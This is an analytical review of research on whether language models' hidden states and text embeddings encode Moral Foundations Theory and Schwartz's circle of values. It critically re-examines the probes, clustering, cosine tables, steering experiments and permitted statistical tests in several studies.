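Tweets vary in many ways besides their moral content. *Morality is Non-Binary* (Jeongwoo Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah, 2024) used about 35,000 tweets that people had labelled using the virtues and vices of five moral foundations. It compared three versions of a sentence-embedding model: one with no further training, one trained further on the tweets without labels, and one trained further with labels to pull tweets of the same category together. In UMAP plots, only the version trained with labels showed visible clusters by foundation.

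The similarity tables in the paper are more informative than the plots. Averaging their entries by type of pair gives these cosines, for held-out tweets in the first two columns and training tweets in the third:

| Pair of tweets | Off the shelf | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same foundation, same valence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Same foundation, opposite valence | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
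| Different foundation, same valence | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Different foundation, opposite valence | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

In an off-the-shelf embedding model, tweets about one virtue are more similar to tweets about other virtues (0.20) than to tweets about the opposing vice (0.15). This is the valence-first case from the toy model of loyalty and betrayal. Two tweets about the same virtue or the same vice are more similar still, so foundations also have an effect, but it is small.

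Training without labels mostly flattened these contrasts, which isn't surprising, because the method doesn't reward grouping by moral content. It pulls together two slightly altered copies of the same tweet and pushes them away from random other tweets, including ones about the same moral foundation.

Single words clustered by moral category better than tweets did. Jeongwoo Park and colleagues also ran k-means with ten clusters on the second moral foundations dictionary and measured the share of words that belonged to the most common category in their cluster. This share was 0.56 for off-the-shelf vectors, 0.45 after training without labels and 0.71 after training with labels. The off-the-shelf vectors therefore recover some of the dictionary's categories, though the dictionary's makers had used vector similarity to choose the words. The off-the-shelf silhouette score was highest with two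 clusters, which would fit a split by valence.

*MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) found the same pattern with images and captions. When the model was trained on morally charged pairs without their labels, its caption embeddings had a silhouette score of about 0.006 for virtue, vice and neutral. Adding the labels raised the score to 0.058 at best, which is still very low.

### Six foundations in OLMo

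Reblitz-Richardson ran the cleanest test so far on three open models from the research institute Ai2: OLMo-2 with about 1 billion parameters, OLMo-2 with about 7 billion, and OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The test used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of six foundations. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidates from handwritten examples, and automatic filters removed the poor ones.

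For the unlabelled test, Reblitz-Richardson averaged each moral sentence's hidden states over its tokens at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. Each layer's averages were then clustered with k-means and with spectral clustering, which groups points using a graph of their similarities. Reblitz-Richardson tried two to eight clusters and kept the number with the best silhouette score. Agreement with the foundations peaked at an AMI of 0.032, at layer 11 of 32, and was near zero or slightly negative at most layers.

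This is a poor match even for a coarser version of the theory. If the program had found only two clusters, matching the individualizing and binding groups, the AMI would have been about 0.55. The sentences were also meant to be clear examples of their foundations, which should have made the task easier.

The results from labelled probes seem to contradict this. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 pairs to distinguish moral sentences from their neutral counterparts, then tested it on the other eight pairs. In the 1-billion-parameter model, all six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer, and none fell below 87.5% at any layer. With 16 test sentences per foundation, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%, but the moral sentences are clearly easy to tell apart from neutral ones.

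### How a probe can find what clustering misses

Part of the explanation is that the care probe only had to distinguish care sentences from their neutral twins, while the clustering program was given only moral sentences and would have had to separate care from loyalty. A general detector of moral content could pass all six probe tests and fail the clustering test completely. The paper describes the foundations themselves as linearly separable, but it doesn't report a classifier that has to choose among the six, which would be the fair comparison.

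The gap would probably remain with such a classifier, because a distinction can be easy to decode and still account for little of the variation between sentences. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, measured this for sentiment in 11 text embedders. Linear probes identified whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative with up to 91.3% accuracy. Yet the average cosine similarity between two sentences with the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between two with opposite sentiment. The sentiment direction accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the total variance in the four embedders for which the paper gives a figure.

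A little arithmetic shows why k-means would ignore such a direction. In the embedder with the best probe, the direction held 4.3% of the variance, so splitting the sentences by sentiment can reduce the total squared distance by at most 4.3%. Cutting a bell curve in half at its mean reduces its variance by $2/\pi$, or about 64%. A direction with no groups in it at all, just a smooth spread of sentence length or formality, therefore beats sentiment once it holds 7% of the variance:

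$$0.64\times7\%\approx4.5\%>4.3\%$$

A probe doesn't have this problem, because training can give a large weight to a direction with little variance and ignore the rest. The same pattern held for emotion, stance on climate change and even the topic of news articles, although Moghadasi cautions that cosine gaps aren't strictly comparable between embedders. But even probes could hardly detect offensive language and hate speech, so that information seems to be missing or at least not linearly encoded.

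In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) show that an irrelevant feature can easily dominate clustering. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. K-means and PCA on the hidden states had separated positive from negative reviews before the word was added, but afterwards both methods separated the prompts by that word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Sentiment still appeared as a weaker grouping in a plot of the first three components. In a second experiment, the methods grouped prompts by the stated opinion of a character called Alice instead of the sentiment of the review.

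We don't know which feature of the sentences determined the clusters in OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that clustering recovers "the shared moral-salience structure" instead of the foundations. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because every clustered sentence was moral, so moral salience could separate them only by degree. Setting and topic are more obvious candidates. The neutral twins controlled for topic within each pair, but clustering the moral sentences alone removes that control. Reading the sentences in each cluster would be a quick way to find out.

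A model can also rely on a distinction that accounts for little of the variance. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) points out that one could rescale a direction and adjust the later layers to compensate, without changing the network's behaviour. An AMI of 0.032 is good evidence that the foundations aren't the main way these sentences differ, but weak evidence about whether the model uses them.

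Training with labels can also turn a minor contrast into the dominant one. Moghadasi added a small network on top of the frozen embedders and trained it on sentiment labels, which raised the sentiment direction's share of the variance to between 85.5% and 96.7%. The new vectors scored 38 to 41 points lower than the originals on a benchmark of general sentence similarity in the three embedders tested. The clear clusters that Jeongwoo Park's team got with labels probably arose the same way. They show that a model can learn to sort tweets by foundation, but not that it already did so before it was trained on labels.

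### What the six directions share

Reblitz-Richardson then compared the six probes by taking the direction given by each probe's weights and computing the cosine between every pair. At layer 7 of the smaller OLMo-2 model, all 15 cosines are positive, with a mean of 0.262. The means are similar at other layers, in OLMoE and in the larger model. The paper calls this pattern "integration". It uses "collapse" for the case where all the directions coincide and "isolation" for the case where they are at right angles.

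Six non-moral concepts provide a baseline: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. With their own matched twins and the same training procedure, their directions had a mean cosine of 0.013. When all six were contrasted with one shared pool of 40 neutral statements instead of their own twins, the mean cosine rose to 0.53, because every direction then included the same step away from that pool. The moral directions don't include this shared step.

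The moral directions therefore share something, but it may be emotion rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also more emotional than their neutral twins. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a control set of emotionally charged but non-moral sentences with matched neutral twins. *Value Entanglement* (2026) examines the related question of whether models mix moral good with other kinds of good.

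The baseline has another weakness, which the paper doesn't discuss. The six foundations are related concepts, while tense, topic and formality are almost unrelated. A set of related concepts, such as six kinds of illness or six kinds of sport, would be a better comparison, and might share a component just as large as the one the foundations share.

The paper's other measure, "effective dimensionality", adds almost no information. It is the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the six directions, and it was five at every layer of every model. Five is the maximum, because PCA first subtracts the average direction, and six points can vary around their average along at most five dimensions. Six random directions also give five, as did the probes on the untrained model.

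Reblitz-Richardson says that a value of five at least rules out collapse, but even that is too generous. Suppose every pair of directions has the same cosine $c$. Each direction is then

$$v_i=\sqrt c\,u+\sqrt{1-c}\,e_i$$

where $u$ is the shared part and the $e_i$ are at right angles to it and to each other. Subtracting the average removes $u$ and leaves five equal components, each with 20% of the variance, whether $c$ is 0.1 or 0.99. What rules out collapse is the low mean cosine.

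### The cosines at layer 7

The published cosines for layer 7 allow a closer look at how the foundations group:

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | | 0.264 | 0.221 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.229 |
| Fairness | | | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.292 | 0.195 |
| Liberty | | | | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.252 |
| Loyalty | | | | | 0.329 | 0.242 |
| Authority | | | | | | 0.298 |

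Moral Foundations Theory predicts higher cosines within its two groups than between them. The mean is 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them, which is no real difference. Three other ways of dividing the foundations into two groups of three do better:

| Division | Within | Between | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, fairness, loyalty / liberty, authority, sanctity | 0.280 | 0.250 | 0.030 |
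| Care, fairness, sanctity / liberty, loyalty, authority | 0.276 | 0.253 | 0.024 |
| Care, liberty, sanctity / fairness, loyalty, authority | 0.270 | 0.257 | 0.012 |
| Care, fairness, liberty / loyalty, authority, sanctity (the theory) | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.005 |

Reblitz-Richardson tested the theory's division with an exact permutation test, which counts how many of the possible divisions have a gap at least as large. Six items split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the theory's division had the largest gap, the p-value would be 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and claims only to have found no evidence for the two groups. At layer 7, the theory's division has the fourth-largest gap, for a p-value of 0.40, and it ranks no higher at any layer of the smaller model.

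One more category would have fixed the test. There are 35 ways to split seven items into a group of three and a group of four, so if the predicted split ranked first, the p-value would be 1/35, or about 0.029. Dividing fairness into equality and proportionality, as Atari and colleagues did in their questionnaire, would add the seventh category.

The theory's grouping fits poorly at layer 7 mostly because liberty's direction is much closer to loyalty and authority than to care and fairness. Liberty was a late addition to the theory. Without it, the mean cosine is 0.283 within the theory's groups and 0.241 between them, a gap about eight times as large as when liberty is included. The theory's division then ranks second out of ten, behind the one that separates care and sanctity from the other three. These are also the top two divisions in the published cosines for the last layer.

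Applying Ward's method to the table shows how much depends on this one foundation:

```
With liberty                       Without liberty

├── care, fairness                 ├── care, sanctity
└──┬── sanctity                    └──┬── fairness
   └──┬── liberty                     └── loyalty, authority
      └── loyalty, authority
```

The left tree, which is also the one in the paper, has the theory's original two groups, with liberty added to the binding side. But removing liberty and running the program again doesn't produce the theory's tree. Neither tree deserves much confidence, because fairness moves to the other branch and care pairs with sanctity when liberty is removed.

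The four-point condition gives a similar result for care, fairness, loyalty and authority. With $1-\cos$ as the distance, the sum is 1.41 for the theory's pairing (care with fairness, loyalty with authority), 1.46 for care with loyalty and fairness with authority, and 1.52 for care with authority and fairness with loyalty. The theory's pairing has the smallest sum, as expected if the theory is right, but by only 0.05. In a perfect tree the two larger sums would be equal, but here they differ by 0.06, so the margin in favour of the theory's pairing is no larger than the distances' deviation from a tree.

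The tendency is clearer at the last layer, where the sums are 1.34, 1.49 and 1.50. This is mainly because loyalty and authority have become more alike, with a cosine of 0.415. I count this as a hint that part of the binding group exists in the model, but one of the three pairings had to come first anyway, and the comparison covers only four of the theory's foundations.

### Care and sanctity

Reblitz-Richardson emphasizes the grouping of care with sanctity, which the theory places in different groups. Care and sanctity were in the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers of the smaller OLMo-2 model, and they were also the most stable pairing in OLMoE. The proposed reason is that both concern protection, with care protecting people from harm and sanctity protecting sacred things from degradation.

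The cosines make the pairing of care and sanctity look less impressive. At layer 7, their cosine is 0.229, below the overall mean of 0.262. They are the two foundations least similar to the rest, with average cosines of 0.230 and 0.243, against 0.286 for both loyalty and authority. Clustering may have paired them only because neither fits anywhere else. But they may be slightly more similar than this explanation implies, since a model with no groups, like the one fitted earlier to Landy and Bartels's scores, would predict a cosine of only about 0.20.

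Ten layers out of 16 isn't a striking count either. If each tree is cut into two clusters, any given pair of the six items will land in the same cluster by chance 40% to 67% of the time, depending on the clusters' sizes. Neighbouring layers also have similar hidden states, so they aren't independent tests.

### Where the arrangement comes from

Reblitz-Richardson writes in the abstract that the structure "reflects corpus statistics", but never measured those statistics. Reblitz-Richardson inferred their role from the lack of a match with the theory and from the similarity between the models, which trained on comparable text. The inference is plausible because co-occurrence explains other hierarchies well. But all three models also processed the same 240 pairs of sentences, so their agreement could come from the way Claude wrote them.

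Jeongwoo Park and colleagues also found care and purity unusually close in their labelled model, with a cosine of 0.495, but they did check which words the tweets in different categories shared. "God" appeared throughout both care and purity, especially in messages about relief after Hurricane Sandy. Betrayal and subversion shared "Obama" and "protest". This suggests that care and purity were close partly because people were praying and helping at the same time after a natural disaster. That part of the similarity comes from the particular tweets collected, not from protection as a moral idea.

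A similar check for OLMo would be to count how often words for care and sanctity occur near each other in ordinary text, and do the same for the other 14 pairs of foundations. If ranking the pairs by count gave roughly the same order as ranking them by cosine, that would support the claim about corpus statistics.

Training checkpoints offer some indirect evidence. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes again on 37 saved versions of the smaller OLMo-2 model from early in its training:

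| Training step | Mean cosine between foundations | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

The shared component grows first, and the foundations then drift slightly apart. This order fits co-occurrence theory, which predicts that models learn broad contrasts before fine ones. The early rise is hard to interpret, because probes that perform near chance have mostly random directions, which are nearly at right angles to each other. The mean cosine would therefore rise as the probes improved, even if the model's arrangement of the foundations stayed the same. The later decline is better evidence, because accuracy was almost flat by then.

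### Dilemmas

If the model combines foundations, a dilemma between two of them should resemble both. Reblitz-Richardson used 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each pair to distinguish its dilemmas from their neutral twins, which gave 15 more directions.

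On average, the plane through a dilemma's two foundation directions contained 11.8% of the dilemma direction's squared length, at the best layer for each type. Planes through two unrelated foundations contained 4.4%, and a random plane would contain 0.1%. Dilemmas that shared a foundation had a mean cosine of 0.273 with each other, compared with 0.196 for dilemmas that didn't. The foundations evidently contribute to how the model represents these sentences, and in nearly equal amounts.

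The other 88% is harder to explain. The paper interprets it as a sign that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". It could instead reflect a difference in style, since the dilemmas read like short stories while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. The paper's tree of all 21 directions supports this explanation. It put the six foundations in one cluster, apart from the dilemmas, but the separation disappeared when the analysis kept only the part of each direction in the moral subspace. Testing stories about one foundation, with no conflict in them, would show how much of the 88% is due to style.

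### Interventions and outside sentences

Reblitz-Richardson also made preliminary interventions on the larger OLMo-2 model. Removing a foundation's direction from the hidden states disturbed continuations about that foundation more than continuations about the others, and adding it had a larger effect at higher strengths. But Reblitz-Richardson did not compare these results with random directions, and rightly calls the checks uncontrolled. The largest effects also came at strengths that push hidden states well outside their normal range.

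The last test replaced Claude's sentences with 30 published vignettes, five per foundation, which people had reliably matched to the intended foundation. Reblitz-Richardson computed the directions as differences of means. The vignette directions again had positive cosines with each other, averaging between 0.42 and 0.62 depending on the layer, which Reblitz-Richardson counted as a replication. However, all the foundations shared a neutral baseline. The same kind of design had produced a mean cosine of 0.53 for unrelated non-moral concepts, so positive cosines here are close to guaranteed.

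More worryingly, the directions from the vignettes matched those from Claude's sentences poorly. The cosine between the two care directions was only 0.19. For authority it was 0.07, and the highest was 0.21, for liberty. Directions for different foundations within the same set were much closer, with a mean cosine of about 0.41 even for Claude's sentences. The source of the sentences seems to have mattered more than the foundation they were about. Five vignettes per foundation give noisy directions, which would lower the match between the sets, so directions from a larger collection might match better. It would also help to compare care in one set with authority in the other. If that cosine is also around 0.19, the two care directions share nothing specific to care.

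## Directions learned from labelled moral and value text

Researchers who start from labels choose the categories in advance, so finding those categories again proves little. They don't choose how similar the resulting directions are to one another, and several recent studies have compared these similarities with Moral Foundations Theory or with Schwartz's circle of values.

### Fourteen models and one set of vignettes

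The largest study of the foundations is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, by Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues. It covers seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each comes in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

The team began with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing that psychologists wrote to illustrate one foundation each. In one, a girl laughs at a student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style and experts reviewed them, bringing the total to 1,325 vignettes. About a sixth describe breaches of social convention and serve as a baseline. A foundation's direction is the difference of means between its vignettes and the baseline. Sentiment is unlikely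 to explain all five directions, because loyalty vignettes were more positive than the baseline on average and authority vignettes were more negative.

Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They scored each post by how far its hidden state lay along a foundation's direction, and compared the scores of posts about that foundation with those of baseline posts. They measured the difference with a standardized Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount one set of scores would have to move to match the other, in units of the spread within each set. The two sets separated for all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71.

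Some of these separations are weak. In the median base model, a random authority post scores higher than a random baseline post 61% of the time, and a random loyalty post does so 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each figure comes from the best layer for that combination, chosen from the layers where the foundation's posts scored higher than the baseline. In the base version of Llama 8B, they scored lower at a third of the layers. Applying the same selection to random directions would show how much separation it produces by itself.

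As with the probes in OLMo, a general direction for moral content could also pass all five tests.

### How the foundations are arranged

The comparisons between foundations are more informative. For each pair, Yu's team built a direction from the two sets of vignettes and measured how well it separated Reddit posts about one foundation from posts about the other. Moral Foundations Theory implies short distances within its individualizing and binding groups and longer ones between them. The models don't show this pattern, and they look more like the people in Landy and Bartels's study:

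| Question | Moral Foundations Theory | Landy and Bartels's scores | The 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is fairness closer to care or to authority? | Care | Authority (57 against 52) | Authority, in 12 models |
| Where does sanctity belong? | With loyalty and authority | Far from everything | Far from the others, in 12 models |
| Are loyalty and authority close? | Yes | Yes (55) | Yes, in all 14 models |

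Yu's team finds that care and sanctity typically each sit apart, while fairness, loyalty and authority sit close together. The same three are the first to merge in Landy and Bartels's scores, and the OLMo directions tend toward the same grouping when liberty is left out. Chance could produce this grouping in any one study, but across the three studies it has more support than the groups proposed by moral foundations theory.

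There are two less interesting possible explanations for the trio: the distances depend on how well directions learned from vignettes work on Reddit posts, and loyalty was the hardest foundation to tell from the baseline. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, the distance between loyalty and authority is 0.07, against 0.82 for sanctity and authority. The small distance could mean that the model represents loyalty and authority similarly, or just that the vignettes gave a poor direction for telling them apart. A classifier trained on the posts would help settle this.

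The other explanation is that care may stand apart because the writing instructions set its scenes among strangers. The published prompt for care vignettes about emotional harm specifies strangers and rules out authority roles and conflict between groups. Vignettes about authority can hardly be written without people such as bosses and teachers, and those about loyalty need a group to betray.

Yu's team suggests a third explanation, that training rewards compliance and so draws fairness, loyalty and authority together. The three are closest together in three instruction-tuned models, which fits this explanation. But loyalty and authority are also close in all seven base models, so instruction tuning can't be the whole cause.

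The paper also treats the separate directions as support for distinct moral foundations over Schein and Gray's single template of harm. This inference is weak because vignettes about dangerous driving and about cheating at cards would also give separate directions, and a harm theorist could accept both directions and still hold that people condemn each act for the harm they see in it.

### Sparse features and steering

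Yu's team used sparse autoencoders to look for finer structure in four of the models. At every fourth layer, they took the ten features most similar to each foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 described each feature from the web pages that activated it most, and people checked the descriptions. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, some care features respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress.

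The method put these features under care by choosing those most similar to the care direction, so their grouping is not independent evidence of a lower level in a moral tree. The vignettes used to find that direction also included a set written specifically about emotional harm. A better test would group the features without using the foundations and then check whether the care features end up together.

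Some of the labels also fit loosely. One feature labelled "authority" responds to "assistant" in job titles, and one labelled "fairness" responds to the strength of evidence in research. No feature received a confident loyalty label.

In the *steering* experiments, Yu's team added or subtracted each foundation's direction in the hidden states, at strengths of up to 20% of a hidden state's usual length. The models then answered Atari and colleagues' revised questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength.

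That count is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a combination passed if the response at even one layer closely fit an upward line. Random directions might pass nearly as often, since almost any smooth response looks straight when the push is small, and a random direction should slope upward at about half the layers. The size of the effect is more informative. For Llama 8B, the reported slopes imply that a full-strength push changes the score by about 0.08 points in the base version and 0.28 in the instruction-tuned version, on a five-point scale.

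The push did little damage to general ability, as scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. The ten sparse features together had a larger effect than the foundation's direction in 17 of 20 combinations.

None of this tests whether the foundations form a hierarchy, because the main experiment scored each direction only on its matching foundation. A direction that made the model agree more with every statement would also have passed that test. If the individualizing group were real in the functional sense, pushing the model toward care should raise its fairness score more than its loyalty score. A table of every direction's effect on every foundation's score would show whether it does.

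One further experiment looked beyond the matching score. It pushed models along the direction from authority to care and measured the effect on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values and on one question about political views. Pushing toward care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two broader scores, the change had the predicted sign in 76% of 84 comparisons, though these overlap because the broader scores partly summarize the individual values. The answer about politics moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models. The experiment also used only one foundation from each group, so it can't show which group fairness, loyalty or sanctity belongs to.

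### A hierarchy that matched the theory

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about the two groups. They found a hierarchical arrangement consistent with Moral Foundations Theory in several mid-sized models. The foundations were easiest to decode in the middle layers, which also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be. The arrangement in these layers most closely matched activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region toward the back of the brain's midline.

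The evidence for the hierarchy comes from *representational similarity analysis*. Researchers measure how different the model's hidden states are for every pair of items, derive a second set of differences from a theory or brain scans, and correlate the two sets. This method can make a hierarchy appear to fit when only its lowest level is real.

Suppose a dataset has 20 sentences for each of five foundations, with a distance of 0 between sentences about the same foundation and 1 between all others. These distances contain no higher groups. If the theory's hierarchy is scored as 0 for the same foundation, 1 for different foundations in the same group and 2 for different groups, the two sets of distances still have a correlation of 0.82. To test the groups, researchers have to leave out pairs of sentences about the same foundation and check whether the correlation remains.

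Karami and colleagues also report orthogonal dimensions for individual foundations and for the higher groups. They used partial least squares correlation, which always returns orthogonal dimensions, so the orthogonality isn't evidence of separate moral concepts.

Reblitz-Richardson reported a null result for the same groups in OLMo, but differences in method could explain the disagreement. The OLMo study first reduced each foundation to one direction, using neutral twins to remove much of the topic and setting. Comparing the hidden states of whole sentences keeps topic and setting, which may happen to line up with the groups. The OLMo test also had too few possible ways of dividing the foundations into groups to reach significance.

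More sentences would solve only part of this problem. A hundred sentences make 4,950 pairs, enough to measure accurately whether care is closer to fairness than to authority in a given model. But even with precise measurements, there would still be a one-in-ten chance of matching the theory's groups by coincidence. Shuffling the labels of individual sentences hides this possibility, because it mainly tests whether the foundations differ from one another.

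The positive and null results could therefore both be correct as reported. Yu's team provides the most direct evidence, since it compared pairs of foundations in 14 models. Its results go against the theory's groups. The three studies would be easier to reconcile if each reported the average similarity for all ten pairs of foundations on a common set of sentences.

### Schwartz's circle in hidden states

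Schwartz's theory allows a stronger test because it makes a more specific prediction, that ten values fall in a particular order around a circle. There are 181,440 possible orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so a match is unlikely to occur by chance.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for the circle using 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots. Models answered the questions with and without an instruction to prioritize one of the ten values, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed that value. For each value, the team calculated two directions, one with the instruction and one without, by taking the difference of means between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't. They then calculated the *shared axis*, the direction that the two have most in common.

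In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first two principal components of the ten shared axes explain 72.5% of their variance, compared with about 22% expected for ten random directions. The axes therefore lie close to a plane, but this doesn't show that they form a circle, because two strong contrasts would also give a high figure and PCA can turn a single scale into an arc.

Han and colleagues therefore compared the positions with Schwartz's circle using *Procrustes analysis*, which rotates, flips and resizes one set of points to fit another as closely as possible. For Schwartz's four broader groups, the fit ($R^2$) was about 0.6 to 0.7. This is weak evidence because four points often fit this well by chance. Four random points in a plane, fitted to the corners of a square, have an average $R^2$ of 0.5 and reach 0.6 about a third of the time. The fit for all ten values was also significantly better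 than for random baselines. This is stronger evidence for a circle, because ten random points fitted to a circle would have an average $R^2$ of only about 0.17.

The study also controls for the wording of its instructions, which included definitions of the values, such as "excitement, novelty, and challenge in life" for stimulation. If that wording had produced the circle, the difference between the directions found with and without the instructions should have shown some trace of it, but the difference did not reproduce the circle. It mostly reflected a general tendency to follow instructions, and adding it to a model's hidden states made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

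In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used a finer version of Schwartz's theory with 20 values. Most of their material came from a collection of 9,324 arguments that people had already labelled by value. They turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used a supporting reason as the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote a value-neutral answer for contrast. For each pair of values, they compared the cosine between the two directions with the cosine of the angle between the values on Schwartz's circle.

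The match depended heavily on how they found the directions. These are the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Source of the directions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Base model, favouring texts with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states with no contrast | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
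| Three methods that optimize the model's answer | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The methods in the last row look for any direction that makes the model choose the answer expressing the value. In the base model, these directions raised the share of such answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the difference of means. A direction can steer the model toward a value without fitting the circle. The circle describes directions found by a particular method from particular texts, and it may have little to do with how the model chooses an answer.

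The published p-value for the best correlation is below $10^{-13}$, but its calculation assumes that all 190 pairs of values are independent, when they come from only 20 values. Shuffling the order of the values would give a fairer test. A correlation near 0.5 would probably still be significant, since 20 values can be ordered in very many ways.

The correlation alone doesn't establish a circle either. If the 20 values formed four equally distant clusters of five neighbours, the correlation with the circle would be about 0.62, higher than any result in the table. But Abootorabi and colleagues also scored the directions against Schwartz's groups. Four separate clusters would score almost 0.8 on that measure, and the best method scored 0.39. The directions fit the circle better than they fit the groups, which is the opposite of what separate clusters would produce.

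A bigger problem is that many arguments express several values. Each argument in the collection produced about 2.7 examples on average, one for each value it was labelled with. Suppose the model's true directions for caring and equality are at right angles, but 30% of the arguments for each also express the other. The measured directions are then roughly $a+0.3b$ and $b+0.3a$, and their cosine is $0.6/1.09\approx0.55$. If people tend to label the same argument with neighbouring values, this overlap could create much of the circle.

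The last column of the table partly tests this. Abootorabi's team favoured arguments with one label, but some values had too few, so about half the examples still had several. The correlations fell by about a third. The team attributes part of the fall to the change in sample, because the correlation for plain hidden states fell too. But those hidden states came from the same arguments, so overlapping labels would also have affected them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation for the difference of means fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. Overlapping labels probably explain only part of the circle.

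Steering tests gave similar results. With directions found by the difference of means, steering toward one value generally helped neighbouring values and hurt opposing ones, after adjusting for how easy each value was to change. This is evidence about behaviour, but it isn't independent of the angles between directions, since two nearly identical directions must have nearly the same effect. A test argument could also express several values, so steering toward equality would help on some arguments labelled as caring.

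The same team ran a smaller check on the moral foundations, using Reddit posts with one agreed label. It followed Atari and colleagues in using six foundations, with proportionality on the binding side. In both models tested, the average cosine between difference-of-means directions was about 0.10 higher within the theory's two groups than between them. Among results with published figures, this is the best evidence for the two groups, but one pair could account for it. Six of the seven within-group pairs are on the binding side. If loyalty and authority had a cosine 0.7 higher than all other pairs, and those pairs were equal, the gap would be exactly 0.10. Yu's team found those two foundations close together in every model.

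### Adding the circle to a classifier

If the circle is a strong regularity in how people write about values, building it into a classifier might improve its predictions. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tried this on sentences labelled with 19 of Schwartz's values. In one version, training penalized predictions more heavily the further they lay from the correct value on the circle. Accuracy hardly changed, and a circle with the values in random order helped just as much:

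| Training penalty | Macro-F1 (accuracy averaged over values) | Average error along Schwartz's circle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| Random circle | 0.295 | 0.127 |
| Schwartz's circle | 0.296 | 0.131 |

This result is only weak evidence against the circle. The classifier could have learned any useful relations between values from its 44,758 training sentences, and only 2,640 of those sentences expressed more than one value.

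In a second version, Yeste and Rosso kept the trained classifier unchanged and adjusted its final choice of labels, rewarding neighbouring values and penalizing opposing ones. The chosen labels became more coherent, and only Schwartz's true order had this effect. But the measure of coherence is based on Schwartz's circle, and penalizing opposing values will reduce errors involving them whether or not the theory is true. Accuracy, which doesn't depend on the circle, stayed about the same.

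The ordinary classifier's mistakes are more informative because its training did not use the circle. It confused neighbouring values slightly more often than distant ones. The correlation between distance and confusion was −0.14, so distance on the circle accounts for about 2% of the variation in which values it confused.

### Text written from a theory

All these studies used labels or definitions from the theory they were testing, so part of the match may be built in, to a degree that depends on the theory. The definitions of care and fairness don't place them in an individualizing group, so vignettes written from those definitions could easily reproduce the five foundations but not the two groups. Yu's team found this pattern. The separation of the foundations is therefore more likely to be built in than their failure to form the expected groups, although rules about who may appear in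 a vignette could affect both.

Schwartz's circle is more prone to this problem because neighbouring values can have very similar definitions. Personal security can be defined as safety in one's immediate environment, and its neighbour, societal security, as safety in the wider society. Any reasonable embedding will place texts that fit these definitions close together. The models' training data also almost certainly includes text about Schwartz's theory, so an instruction that names a value may bring in what psychologists have written about its neighbours.

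The existing controls deal with parts of the problem:

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test vignette directions on Reddit posts (Yu and colleagues) | Directions that work only on the vignettes' style | The directions still come from scenes written for the theory |
| Compare answers with and without a value instruction (Han and colleagues) | A circle that comes only from the instruction | The judge of the answers still uses the theory's values |
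| Paraphrase every question and answer (Abootorabi and colleagues) | Dependence on particular words | The subject matter is the same |
| Put the values in random order (Yeste and Rosso) | Gains that any circle would bring | A score based on the true circle still favours the true order |

Paraphrasing the arguments had little effect on the main result. The correlation for the difference of means stayed at 0.46 in Qwen, so the circle doesn't depend on exact wording. It could still depend on topic, because paraphrasing an argument about national security, for example, doesn't change its topic.

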